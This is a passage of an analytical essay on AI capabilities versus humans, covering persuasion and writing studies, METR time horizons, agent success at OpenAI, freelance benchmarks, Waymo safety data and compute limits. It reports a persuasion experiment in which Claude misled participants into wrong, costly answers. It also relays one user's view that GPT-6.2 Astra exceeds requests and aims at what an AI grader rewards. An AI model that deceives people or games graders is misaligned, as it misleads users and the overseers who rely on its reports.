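
This result does not test the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it, because participants in an online study give up nothing by changing their opinion on a policy. They had already objected to such evidence in their essay. In some tests from an earlier study they discuss, participants only had to say whether they believed a claim. In others, participants were encouraged to give a £20 bonus to charity, but people often donate voluntarily.

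*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants earned money for correct quiz answers. Either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for success tried to talk them into a particular answer. The AI succeeded more often than the people did, even when it argued for wrong answers, which reduced participants' earnings. But the participants thought they were following good advice, so the AI deceived them about facts and did not get them to act knowingly against their interests. The human persuaders were ordinary participants, not trained persuaders.

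A proper test would set AI against trained persuaders, preferably in teams, and have both try to get people to do something clearly bad for themselves. Ethics committees would allow this only for small stakes, such as choosing the worse of two payments. The prediction may therefore be impossible to test in the cases that matter most, such as persuading a guard to let a prisoner go or an employee to hand over a company's passwords.

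However, the debate results weaken the reason behind the prediction. If skilled people were close to the limit of persuasion in general, an AI system could not have shifted opinions 50% more than champion debaters did. Anyone defending the prediction has to argue that self-interest makes people much harder to persuade, and that skill does little to overcome this. That could well be true, but it is a narrower claim than that human persuaders are near the limit.

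The experiment's format may have favoured AI. Debaters compete by speaking, but here they had to type. The researchers had recruited debaters because earlier work found that conversations dense with arguments and facts were particularly good at changing views on policy. An AI system can produce a paragraph of relevant facts in seconds, while a person has to remember or look up each one. If this is the main cause of the gap, speed matters more in persuasion than Narayanan and Kapoor assumed, and the gap could be smaller face to face, where a speaker can respond to a frown and the listener has time for only one argument at a time.

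### Writing for readers

In creative writing, readers' reactions are the measure of success, and no later event can prove them wrong. The usual experiment is a blind comparison, in which readers choose the better of two texts without knowing who wrote them.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, is one of the most careful comparisons of AI with trained writers. They asked writers from graduate writing programmes, as well as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to produce passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors. Twenty-eight expert writers and 131 ordinary readers judged the results.

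The result depended on how the researchers prepared the AI. When they gave the models only instructions and examples, the experts strongly preferred the human passages. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of the author it was to imitate. Chakrabarty and Dhillon give the experts' choices as percentages in a later report on the contest, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026).

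| How the AI was prepared | Experts who preferred the human text | Experts who preferred the AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and examples | 82.7% | 17.3% |
| Further training on the author's complete works | 38% | 62% |

Ordinary readers judged the AI passages more favourably from the start, and they also preferred the fine-tuned model's work. Fine-tuning helped partly by removing telltale habits, such as a high density of clichés. Automatic detectors flagged 97% of the passages from the first condition as machine-written, but only 3% of the fine-tuned model's. The median cost of training the model and producing the text was $81 per author.

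The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence held a more informal contest in 2025, asking readers of his blog to rate eight very short stories. Four were by published novelists, including Lawrence, and four were by ChatGPT. On average, readers rated the AI stories higher, and they could not reliably tell which were which. Eight stories are far too few for a general conclusion, since one weak story could decide the result, and the readers were self-selected. But the novelists were successful professionals writing in their own genre.

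These results refute the claim that expert readers will always prefer a trained writer's prose to a machine's. They are weaker evidence on whether AI has surpassed the best authors. In the larger study, the human writers were imitating another author's style, and they competed against a model trained on everything that author had published. Winning such a contest shows great skill at imitation, but it does not test the ability to invent a style, as the award-winning authors being imitated had done.

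Preference is also an incomplete measure, even in a fair comparison. Suppose six out of ten readers slightly prefer one story to another, while the other four find the first dull and love the second. The first story wins 60% of the votes, but many people would say the second is the greater achievement. Votes don't record how much a story meant to each reader. Literary reputations often depend on a minority of devoted readers, and sometimes on readers born long after the author died.

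Comparing texts one pair at a time also hides repetition across a larger set. A reader who enjoys one AI story might be bored by the tenth if they all use the same kinds of plot and image. Doshi and Hauser found a related effect in a 2024 experiment in *Science Advances*. People who got story ideas from AI wrote stories that readers rated more highly, but the stories were more similar to each other than those written without AI. An AI could therefore beat every individual writer in blind comparisons and still produce a less varied body of work than the writers do together.

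Some readers also care who wrote a text. A war memoir means more to them if the author was there. If that counts as part of the work's quality, no machine can match it, however well it writes, but this barrier comes from how quality is defined. Blind tests deliberately hide who wrote each text, so they are the right way to compare the writing itself but don't predict well what people will buy.

The biggest gap in the evidence concerns length. A novel of 90,000 words is 200 times as long as the longest passage in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, and its author has to keep the plot consistent, develop the characters and keep readers interested. Reading two such novels takes about 12.5 hours at 240 words a minute, so a blind test of one pair with 100 readers would take about 1,250 hours of reading.

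## Performance in real use: research work, freelance jobs and driving

Unlike an exam question, most paid work takes days or weeks, depends on things nobody wrote down, and has to satisfy someone with their own idea of a good result. Companies now record how often AI agents finish such work, and driverless cars have driven enough miles to be compared with human drivers.

### How long a task AI can finish

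METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A model with a four-hour horizon may finish a four-hour task in ten minutes.

METR began by timing people with relevant expertise on a collection of software and research tasks, as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describes. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model then attempts every task about eight times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

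p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, T is the 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is T divided by 4^(1/β). If T is four hours and β is 1, the model completes half of four-hour tasks and 80% of one-hour tasks.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the 50% horizon has grown from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. But METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and few remained that could show where it fails.

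On 20 November 2026, METR published a new version that added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

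Models did much worse on open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff work in AI testing, so their verdict on the designs carries weight, but they set a high standard that many human proposals would also miss.

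### What a 50% horizon implies about reliability

Few employers would accept work that fails half the time. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a chart based on a 50% success rate does not measure reliability, and that nobody has data for success rates of 95% or 99%.

Toby Ord proposed a simple way to estimate the missing values in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its chance of getting through a task of length t is then

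S(t) = (1/2)^(t/T)

where T is again the 50% horizon. This is the formula for radioactive decay, with T as the half-life. To find the horizon for a success rate s, one solves S(t) = s, which gives t = T × ln(s)/ln(0.5). The table applies this to a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

| Required success rate | Horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | Horizon if the 50% horizon is 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32, about a third | 12.9 hours |
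| 90% | 0.15 | 6.1 hours |
| 99% | 0.0145, about a seventieth | 35 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 3.5 minutes |

On this model, an agent that can complete a week-long task half the time can complete tasks of about half an hour 99% of the time. Optimists can also draw confidence from the model, because each time the 50% horizon doubles, the horizon at every other reliability level doubles too. Going from 50% to 99% reliability on tasks of the same length takes about six doublings, or 22 months at a rate of one every 3.6 months.

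Measured 80% horizons are shorter than the model predicts. The figures for GPT-5 come from METR, as reported by forum user tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, and those for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR (2026) later re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, which changed the values somewhat.

| Model | Measured 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted from it | Measured 80% horizon |
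|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | at least 5 h | about 4 h |

This is probably because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose a model has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the rest. Its average success rate falls to 80% at 40 minutes, mainly because of failures on the difficult half, and to 50% at about three hours. The ratio of these two times is 0.22, instead of the 0.32 expected from a single constant failure rate, even though the failure rate is constant within each group.

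This makes any estimate of the 99% horizon very uncertain. For Claude Opus 4.5, Ord's formula gives about four minutes, while the type of curve METR uses, drawn through the two measured values, gives about seven seconds. Both curves pass through the same 50% point. Only measurements on many short tasks could show which is more accurate.

### OpenAI's records of its own research

Since September 2026, OpenAI has published figures on how its researchers use coding agents. The November edition, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates how often agents completed tasks on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

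The October agents therefore did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than the March agents did on tasks half as long. The rates also vary greatly by type of work.

| Type of work | Success rate without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving models | 25% |

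The figures for technical questions and environments come from the Russian site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The article also reports OpenAI's warning that the trend does not depend on the models alone, because staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. For example, if half of all delegated tasks were monitoring and half were inference code, the average would be 52%. If monitoring rose to four-fifths of those tasks, the average would rise to 68% without any improvement in the agents. Changes in delegation can also lower the average, since people who trust an agent more may give it harder work.

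Success is also difficult to judge. In the September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI classifier examined each session's records and estimated the outcome and how long a person would have needed. OpenAI left out sessions with an uncertain outcome, which distorts the success rate if failures are harder to recognise than successes, or the reverse. More than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI nevertheless announced that it had an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

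The records contain no human baseline, so the agents' 46% success rate can't be compared with that of OpenAI's researchers on the same tasks, which might be far higher. Research tasks often fail when people do them too, because the idea was wrong or the equipment broke. The company's staff evidently find the agents useful as they are. When OpenAI asked what they would trade to keep the agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power.

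Staff still see a human advantage in judgement. According to the iXBT article, researchers said people had supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, and were better than the agents at choosing promising directions and at judging code, data and scientific writing. One pretraining specialist agreed but was not at all sure this would last. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

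### Minutes or hours

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Naam uses these records to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do. He finds that agents handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faults in the agents' tools.

Benchmark trends suggest that AI can complete much longer tasks than companies' internal figures do. METR measured an 80% horizon of about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. For newer models, forecasters extrapolate from the Epoch Capabilities Index, because the 80% horizon has doubled with about every five-point gain on the index. Naam calculates that these estimates, roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, are 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' internal figures.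 He adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

The two measures differ in almost every respect.

| | METR's original benchmark | OpenAI's records |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | A fixed set, each complete in itself | Whatever staff delegate that month |
| Human time | Measured, for a generally skilled programmer | Estimated from the session |
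| Success | An automatic score | A classifier's reading of the outcome |
| Unclear requests | Rare | Common |

Part of the gap arises because METR's scale uses the time a skilled outsider would need, while OpenAI's uses the time its own researchers would need. Naam acknowledges that a specialist who knows a project can be up to ten times as fast as a skilled outsider, so a task that takes METR's outsider five hours might take an OpenAI researcher 30 minutes. If the full factor of ten applied, the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps would shrink to about threefold and fourfold. Nobody has timed both groups on OpenAI's tasks, so the right correction could be anywhere between a factor of one and a factor of ten.

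Naam's choice of an 80% success rate matters just as much. Agents at OpenAI complete nearly half of the tasks that take two to four hours, so their horizon at a 50% success rate is hours rather than minutes. The 80% threshold is defensible because a user has to check everything an unreliable agent does. But the horizon's growth can also depend on the success rate chosen. In seven months, agents more than doubled the length of task they complete about a quarter of the time. If the remaining failures on short tasks come mostly from bad instructions, the 80% horizon would hardly move however capable the model became.

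Defenders of the benchmarks reply that the trend matters more than the level. Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, quotes a critic who points to rapid exponential growth on various measures, including METR's horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index. A 33-fold gap puts real horizons only about five doublings behind measured ones, or a year and a half at METR's latest pace. This reply works only if real horizons double as quickly as measured ones. Naam's evidence that they don't covers only five months at one company, whose mix of tasks was changing.

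METR never claimed that its tasks were typical of paid work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin reviews the differences METR lists: a program must be able to score every task, no task involves working with or against others, resources are rarely scarce, and few tasks penalise a single mistake. Witkin thinks these flaws, along with a small and biased sample of human testers, make the chart almost meaningless. That goes too far, because models that score higher on it also do more of OpenAI's real work. But a model's time horizon on these tasks shouldn't be read as the length of job it can do. METR had already started to look at other kinds of task, including computer use and self-driving, in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), using data it considered less robust.

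### Work that a client has to accept

A more direct test is to give AI a complete job and see whether the client would accept the result. The Remote Labor Index, published by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI in October 2025, does this with 240 paid projects that freelancers had already completed, including product design, architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The average project had taken a person about 29 hours and cost about $630. The AI agent received the same brief and files as the freelancer, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

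The best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Many failures were basic. Agents delivered corrupt files, videos a few seconds long when the brief asked for several minutes, or drawings of a house that did not match from one view to the next. An agent that could inspect its own work properly would have noticed most of these. The agents tested date from late 2025, and other scores have risen since then, so the result is a poor guide to what current agents would achieve. It is useful as a contrast with benchmarks from the same period, on which models could already do software tasks lasting hours about half the time.

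METR tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a real project that needs no human judge. Volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's very uncertain estimate that each further 1% of speed costs about $2,500 when humans do the work. METR then gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up an already highly optimised version. GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise.

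METR uses such results to estimate the budget at which a person and an agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget and the person above it. The estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300. The speed of a training run is easy to check, so a lack of reliable scoring cannot explain why the agents fell behind. The project's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, but that many were not very original. Two leading human contributors said that they, too, had spent most of their time on ideas that did not work.

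### Why agents do worse at real jobs

The simplest explanation for why AI agents succeed less often on longer tasks is that errors accumulate. By Ord's formula, if only the length of a task mattered, doubling it would square the chance of success. OpenAI's agents succeed on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, so they should succeed on about 21% of tasks twice as long, but they actually succeed on 35%.

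A constant failure rate fits the short tasks even less well. At that rate, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time at 16 minutes, Naam's adjusted figure, should complete only 8% of three-hour tasks, but the actual figure is close to half. Many failures on short tasks must therefore have causes that do not grow with task length, unless staff delegate very different kinds of work at different lengths. Better error correction would help with long jobs but would not prevent these other failures.

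Missing context is a plausible explanation for the rest. Lee notes that workplace tasks connect to other tasks, goals change along the way, and people may disagree afterwards on whether the work was good. A researcher who asks an agent to "rerun last week's comparison with the new data" knows which comparison and data are meant and which known fault to ignore, but the agent may know none of this. In Majumdar's terms, this is a resolvable gap, and a company can narrow it by giving the agent access to its messages and records.

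Access does not help an agent that misreads what it has. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. He says it also tends to do more than he asked and to produce what an AI grader would rate highly. This is one experienced user's impression, though he says most of the reactions he saw were also negative. If training on automatic scores encourages this behaviour, the method that made agents good at verifiable tasks may be making them worse at other tasks.

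The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel emphasised a different cause in a 2025 essay, models' failure to learn on the job as people do. A model's connection strengths normally stay fixed once training ends, so it starts each job with the same abilities, plus any notes its harness supplies. Suppose a team has 100 unwritten conventions and each task involves three of them. After 50 tasks, a newcomer who learns each convention from a single correction will know about 78 and break fewer than one per task on average, while an agent that remembers nothing will still break three.

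Notes can fix this example, because a convention is easy to write down, but they work less well for skills that people cannot put into words, such as an editor's sense of when a paragraph drags. Memory can make a large difference within a single task, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed, but learning over months is a different problem. Developers could regularly retrain a model on the records of its work, but that costs money, raises privacy questions, and risks damaging other abilities. To find out how much this explains, a company would have to compare an agent's hundredth task for a team with its first, and do the same for new employees.

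### Driving and the problem of rare events

For years, driving was the standard example of a job that AI could almost do. By the early 2010s, cars could follow lanes and stop at lights, but sceptics argued that the rest of driving consisted of endless rare events, such as a mattress on the road, a police officer waving traffic through a red light, or a child in a Halloween costume.

A calculation shows why this looked so hard. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of unusual situation, and a car meets each kind on average once in 100 million miles. It will meet an unusual situation about every 10,000 miles, or about once a year for an ordinary driver. A developer who has recorded 10 million miles will have seen about 1,000 such events but fewer than a tenth of the kinds. Most of the unusual situations its cars meet next will be of kinds it has not recorded. Even after 100 million miles, more than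 a third of the kinds will remain unseen.

Forecasts about self-driving cars have been both too pessimistic and too optimistic. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that would be very hard to program. In 2010 Google revealed that its cars had driven 140,000 miles on public roads, with a person ready to take over. But Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years, and Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. In October 2020 the United States had one driverless service open to the general public, run by Google's sister company Waymo in part of the Phoenix area.

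Waymo has since produced the best evidence on safety. In a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025), Kusano and colleagues analysed 56.7 million miles its cars drove without anyone at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. They compared the cars' crashes, which American law requires Waymo to report, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

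| Type of crash | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Suspected serious injury or death | 85% lower |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 92% lower |
| Injury to a cyclist | 82% lower |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 82% lower |
| Injury in a collision between vehicles at a junction | 96% lower |

Serious crashes are so rare that the first figure has a wide 95% interval, from 39% to 99%. Waymo's later figures, covering 127 million miles up to September 2025, again show about 90% fewer serious crashes. The researchers work for Waymo, which is a reason for caution, but anyone can check the crash reports. A study with the insurer Swiss Re used insurance claims instead, and found 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles than human drivers would have caused.

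Deaths are harder to assess because American drivers have only about one fatal crash per 100 million miles. If a fleet has the same rate r per mile, its chance of driving m miles without a fatal crash is e^(−rm). To be 95% sure that the fleet is better, this chance has to be below 5%, so m must be at least 3/r. The research organisation RAND used this reasoning in 2016 to show that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. The peer-reviewed study covers about a fifth of that distance.

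The human baseline is the average for all drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A sober, attentive professional has fewer crashes, so the figures do not show that the cars outperform the best drivers. Waymo also made the task easier by choosing cities with little snow, mapping every street in advance and fitting each car with laser sensors and radar as well as cameras. The human rates cover the same kinds of street, but people can also drive to a village Waymo has never mapped.

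The cars also get help from people. When a car's software can't determine what to do, it can send a question to a remote worker, who looks through the car's cameras and answers or suggests a path. According to Waymo, the car still does the driving and can reject the suggestion. Its former rival Cruise said in 2023 that remote staff were assisting its cars 2–4% of the time. This help makes rare events much easier to deal with, because the car only has to detect that a scene is unusual, slow down safely and request help, rather than interpret the scene itself.

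That approach fails when many cars need help at once. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but some sent requests for confirmation first. The requests piled up, and cars blocked junctions until the company suspended its service. In the same month Waymo recalled its software because cars in Austin had illegally passed stopped school buses about twenty times. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, another robotaxi company, struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. California withdrew Cruise's permit, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the service a year later.

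The school bus recall also shows how a fleet can learn on the job even though no single car does. Engineers correct the software once and every car gets the correction, whereas each human driver has to learn from their own mistakes. An office agent would learn the same way if a mistake at one company were used to improve its work at all the others. That is harder to arrange, because companies do things differently and do not want to share their records.

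## Computing power as a limit on further progress

Retraining models, giving them more practice and letting them think for longer all take computing power. If the supply stopped growing, developers would find it harder to fix most of the weaknesses described so far. Dettmers is referring to such a shortage when he argues that AGI will not happen. Whether he is right depends on how much more computing power companies can get and how well improved research can compensate for any shortfall.

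### How large training runs could become by 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024) estimates that a single training run could probably reach 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations by 2030. That is about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 took, and GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2 by a similar factor. The computation used in the largest runs had been growing about fourfold a year.

The table shows the largest run that each of four possible constraints would allow.

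| Constraint | Expected supply in 2030 | Largest training run, in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power at sites across the United States | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | equivalent of 20 to 400 million Nvidia H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data, including images and video | 400 to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
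| Delays within a run | present types of chip and network | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The power calculation starts from Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which trained on 16,000 H100 chips. With cooling and other equipment, each chip needed about 1,700 watts, or 27 megawatts in total. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be about 5,000 times as large. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, less precise arithmetic to double the work done per watt, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 GW. The nearly 300 data centres in Northern Virginia, the largest cluster in the United States, together had 5 GW.

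Delays matter because training is partly sequential. For each update, the data must pass through all the network's layers in order and back again before the next update can begin. If each update took at least one second, a nine-month run could include at most about 24 million updates. Developers can process more text in each update, but beyond a certain amount the extra text hardly improves the update.

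Epoch AI expected power to run short first, followed by chips. Its ranges are so wide that the low estimates for power would stop growth well before 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, while the high estimate for a network of sites would allow ten times that amount.

### Supply in late 2026

Developers seem to be slightly behind this schedule. If training runs had grown fourfold each year since GPT-4's release in March 2023, they would have reached about 2.6 × 10²⁷ operations by September 2026, but the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is only nearly 10²⁷. From there, the same growth rate would take them to 2 × 10²⁹ in the middle of 2030.

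Chip production is growing quickly, but more slowly than training runs have grown. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, with the computing power of 2 million H100s. If its shipments kept growing 2.5-fold a year, Broadcom alone would ship the equivalent of 78 million H100s in the third quarter of 2030. The 2024 study's central estimate of 100 million H100s for training therefore looks attainable.

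The computing power used in the largest training runs can't keep growing fourfold a year if the supply of AI chips grows only 2.5-fold. Each year, the largest run would need 1.6 times as large a share of the world's AI chips. If the largest run used 5% of them today, the largest run in four years would use about a third. Longer runs and less precise arithmetic can delay the problem, but eventually the largest runs can grow only as fast as the chip supply.

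Power supply falls further short of what the trend requires. Epoch AI has used an estimate of 5 GW for all AI data centres in the United States, split about equally between training, experiments and serving users. If the trend continued, a single training run in 2030 would need more than that total. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports a similar projection that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 GW. Epoch AI thought companies could probably find the chips and the money, but might not find enough power.

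Epoch AI's later report, *AI in 2030*, still finds it feasible for present trends to last until 2030. According to the report, the most credible causes of a break in the trend would be a change in investors' mood, tight regulation, a shortage of chips or energy, or AI taking over a large part of AI research.

So far, revenue has grown fast enough to support the spending. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of that increase came from Anthropic, whose revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, a rate no company can sustain for long.

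### Physical limits and financial limits

A financial limit on computing power gives much weaker support than a physical limit to the claim that AI will never do a task. The financial limit lasts only until the price falls or the developer's budget grows, whereas no amount of money can remove a physical limit.

The limit on power is mainly financial, though construction is also slow. The United States has about 1,200 GW of generating capacity, 200 times what the training run projected for 2030 would need. Epoch AI estimates that power infrastructure would cost about 40% as much as the chips it supplies, and that companies could add gas or solar plants within three to five years of deciding to build them. Delays within a run are closer to a physical limit, because signals take time to travel between chips. But the estimated cap on the size of a run is 15 to 500 times the 2030 projection, and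 better networks could raise it.

Financial limits can still be severe. If the leading supercomputer costs $200 billion in 2030 and that figure doubles every year, the leading supercomputer in 2035 would cost $6.4 trillion, about a fifth of what the American economy now produces in a year. Spending would have to stop growing at that rate, and computing power would then increase mostly through better chips.

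Reaching a given level of ability takes less computing power and electricity each year. Villalobos and colleagues cited an estimate that the computing power needed for a given performance falls by a factor of 2.5 a year, and Epoch AI finds that chips' computation per watt has grown by a factor of 1.28 a year. If both trends continued for four years, a model that now takes 6 gigawatts to train would take about 60 megawatts. A company that cannot afford to train such a model now might easily afford it then.

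The same applies to the cost of using a model. GPT-6 Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $340 per game, 19 times what ARC Prize paid a successful human player. If the cost of that performance fell 2.5-fold a year, it would match the human price in a little over three years. Sceptics who argue from cost therefore need to explain why the price will stop falling before it reaches the human level.

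One possible reason is that researchers find these savings by running experiments, which also take computing power. If chips for experiments become scarce, efficiency might improve more slowly too.

### Whether researchers can make up for scarce chips

More or better researchers could get more out of the same chips by choosing experiments carefully, stopping bad ones early and learning more from each result. AI systems could do much of this work themselves. Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

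Y = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Y is research output, C is the computing power available for experiments, and L is research labour, human or AI. All three equal 1 at the start, and the halves give both inputs equal weight. The elasticity σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more computing power per unit of labour.

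At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, and with computing power fixed at 1 the formula becomes Y = 1/(½ + ½/L). As L grows, ½/L approaches zero and Y approaches 2. At σ = 2, ρ is ½ and the formula becomes Y = (½ + ½√L)², which grows without limit as L does.

| Elasticity σ | Output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
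| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | unlimited |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | unlimited |

When σ is below 1, output has an upper bound. With equal weights, the bound is 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which rises steeply as σ approaches 1. Knowing only that labour and computing power are "complements" (σ below 1) is therefore not enough to tell whether the bottleneck is serious. At σ = 0.5, progress could never go more than twice as fast, but at σ = 0.9 the bottleneck would have no noticeable effect for a long time. The bound also depends on the weights. If computing power had a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the bound at σ = 0.5 would be 10.

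The bound applies to the rate of progress. At σ = 0.5, a company with unlimited researchers and no new chips would still improve its models twice as fast as before, as long as it didn't run out of things to discover.

### Why estimates of the elasticity disagree

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) cite three studies of computing power as a bottleneck on AI research and conclude that it could dampen acceleration, though some speed-up seems plausible. In one of them, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 and got two very different results.

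Whitfill and Wu used prices and purchases to estimate how easily computing power and researchers can replace each other. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries, and the companies bought far more of it per researcher. The basic version of their economic model gave an elasticity of about 2.6, which would mean the two replace each other easily. In the other version, they counted how many experiments a company could run at the scale of the leading models. That number grew much less, because the models had grown too. A company with ten times as much computing power, whose models each need ten times as much, can run no more full-size experiments than before. This version gave an elasticity of about zero, which would make computing power a hard limit on research.

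The disagreement is therefore about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Small experiments are sometimes enough, since developers regularly use scaling laws fitted to small models to plan large ones. But they can also mislead, as they misled Kaplan and colleagues about model size. Data from four companies can't settle the question, and the answer may differ between kinds of research.

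Anthropic reported that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR (2026), calculates what this implies if research consists of coding and other work, such as choosing what to test. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two is below roughly 0.5, an eightfold rise in code would mean that coding had become at least 23 times as fast, because researchers would spend much of the time they saved on other work. Kwa concludes that coding agents plausibly make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

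If coding used to take a third of a researcher's time and σ is 1, producing eight times as much code raises research output by a factor of only 8^(1/3), or 2. The company's overall gain could be smaller still if its researchers then had to wait for chips.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on how fast AI research is moving comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, headcounts and internal surveys. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and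 a half full-time staff, and METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table shows how fast the scores have risen since October 2025 compared with the period before.

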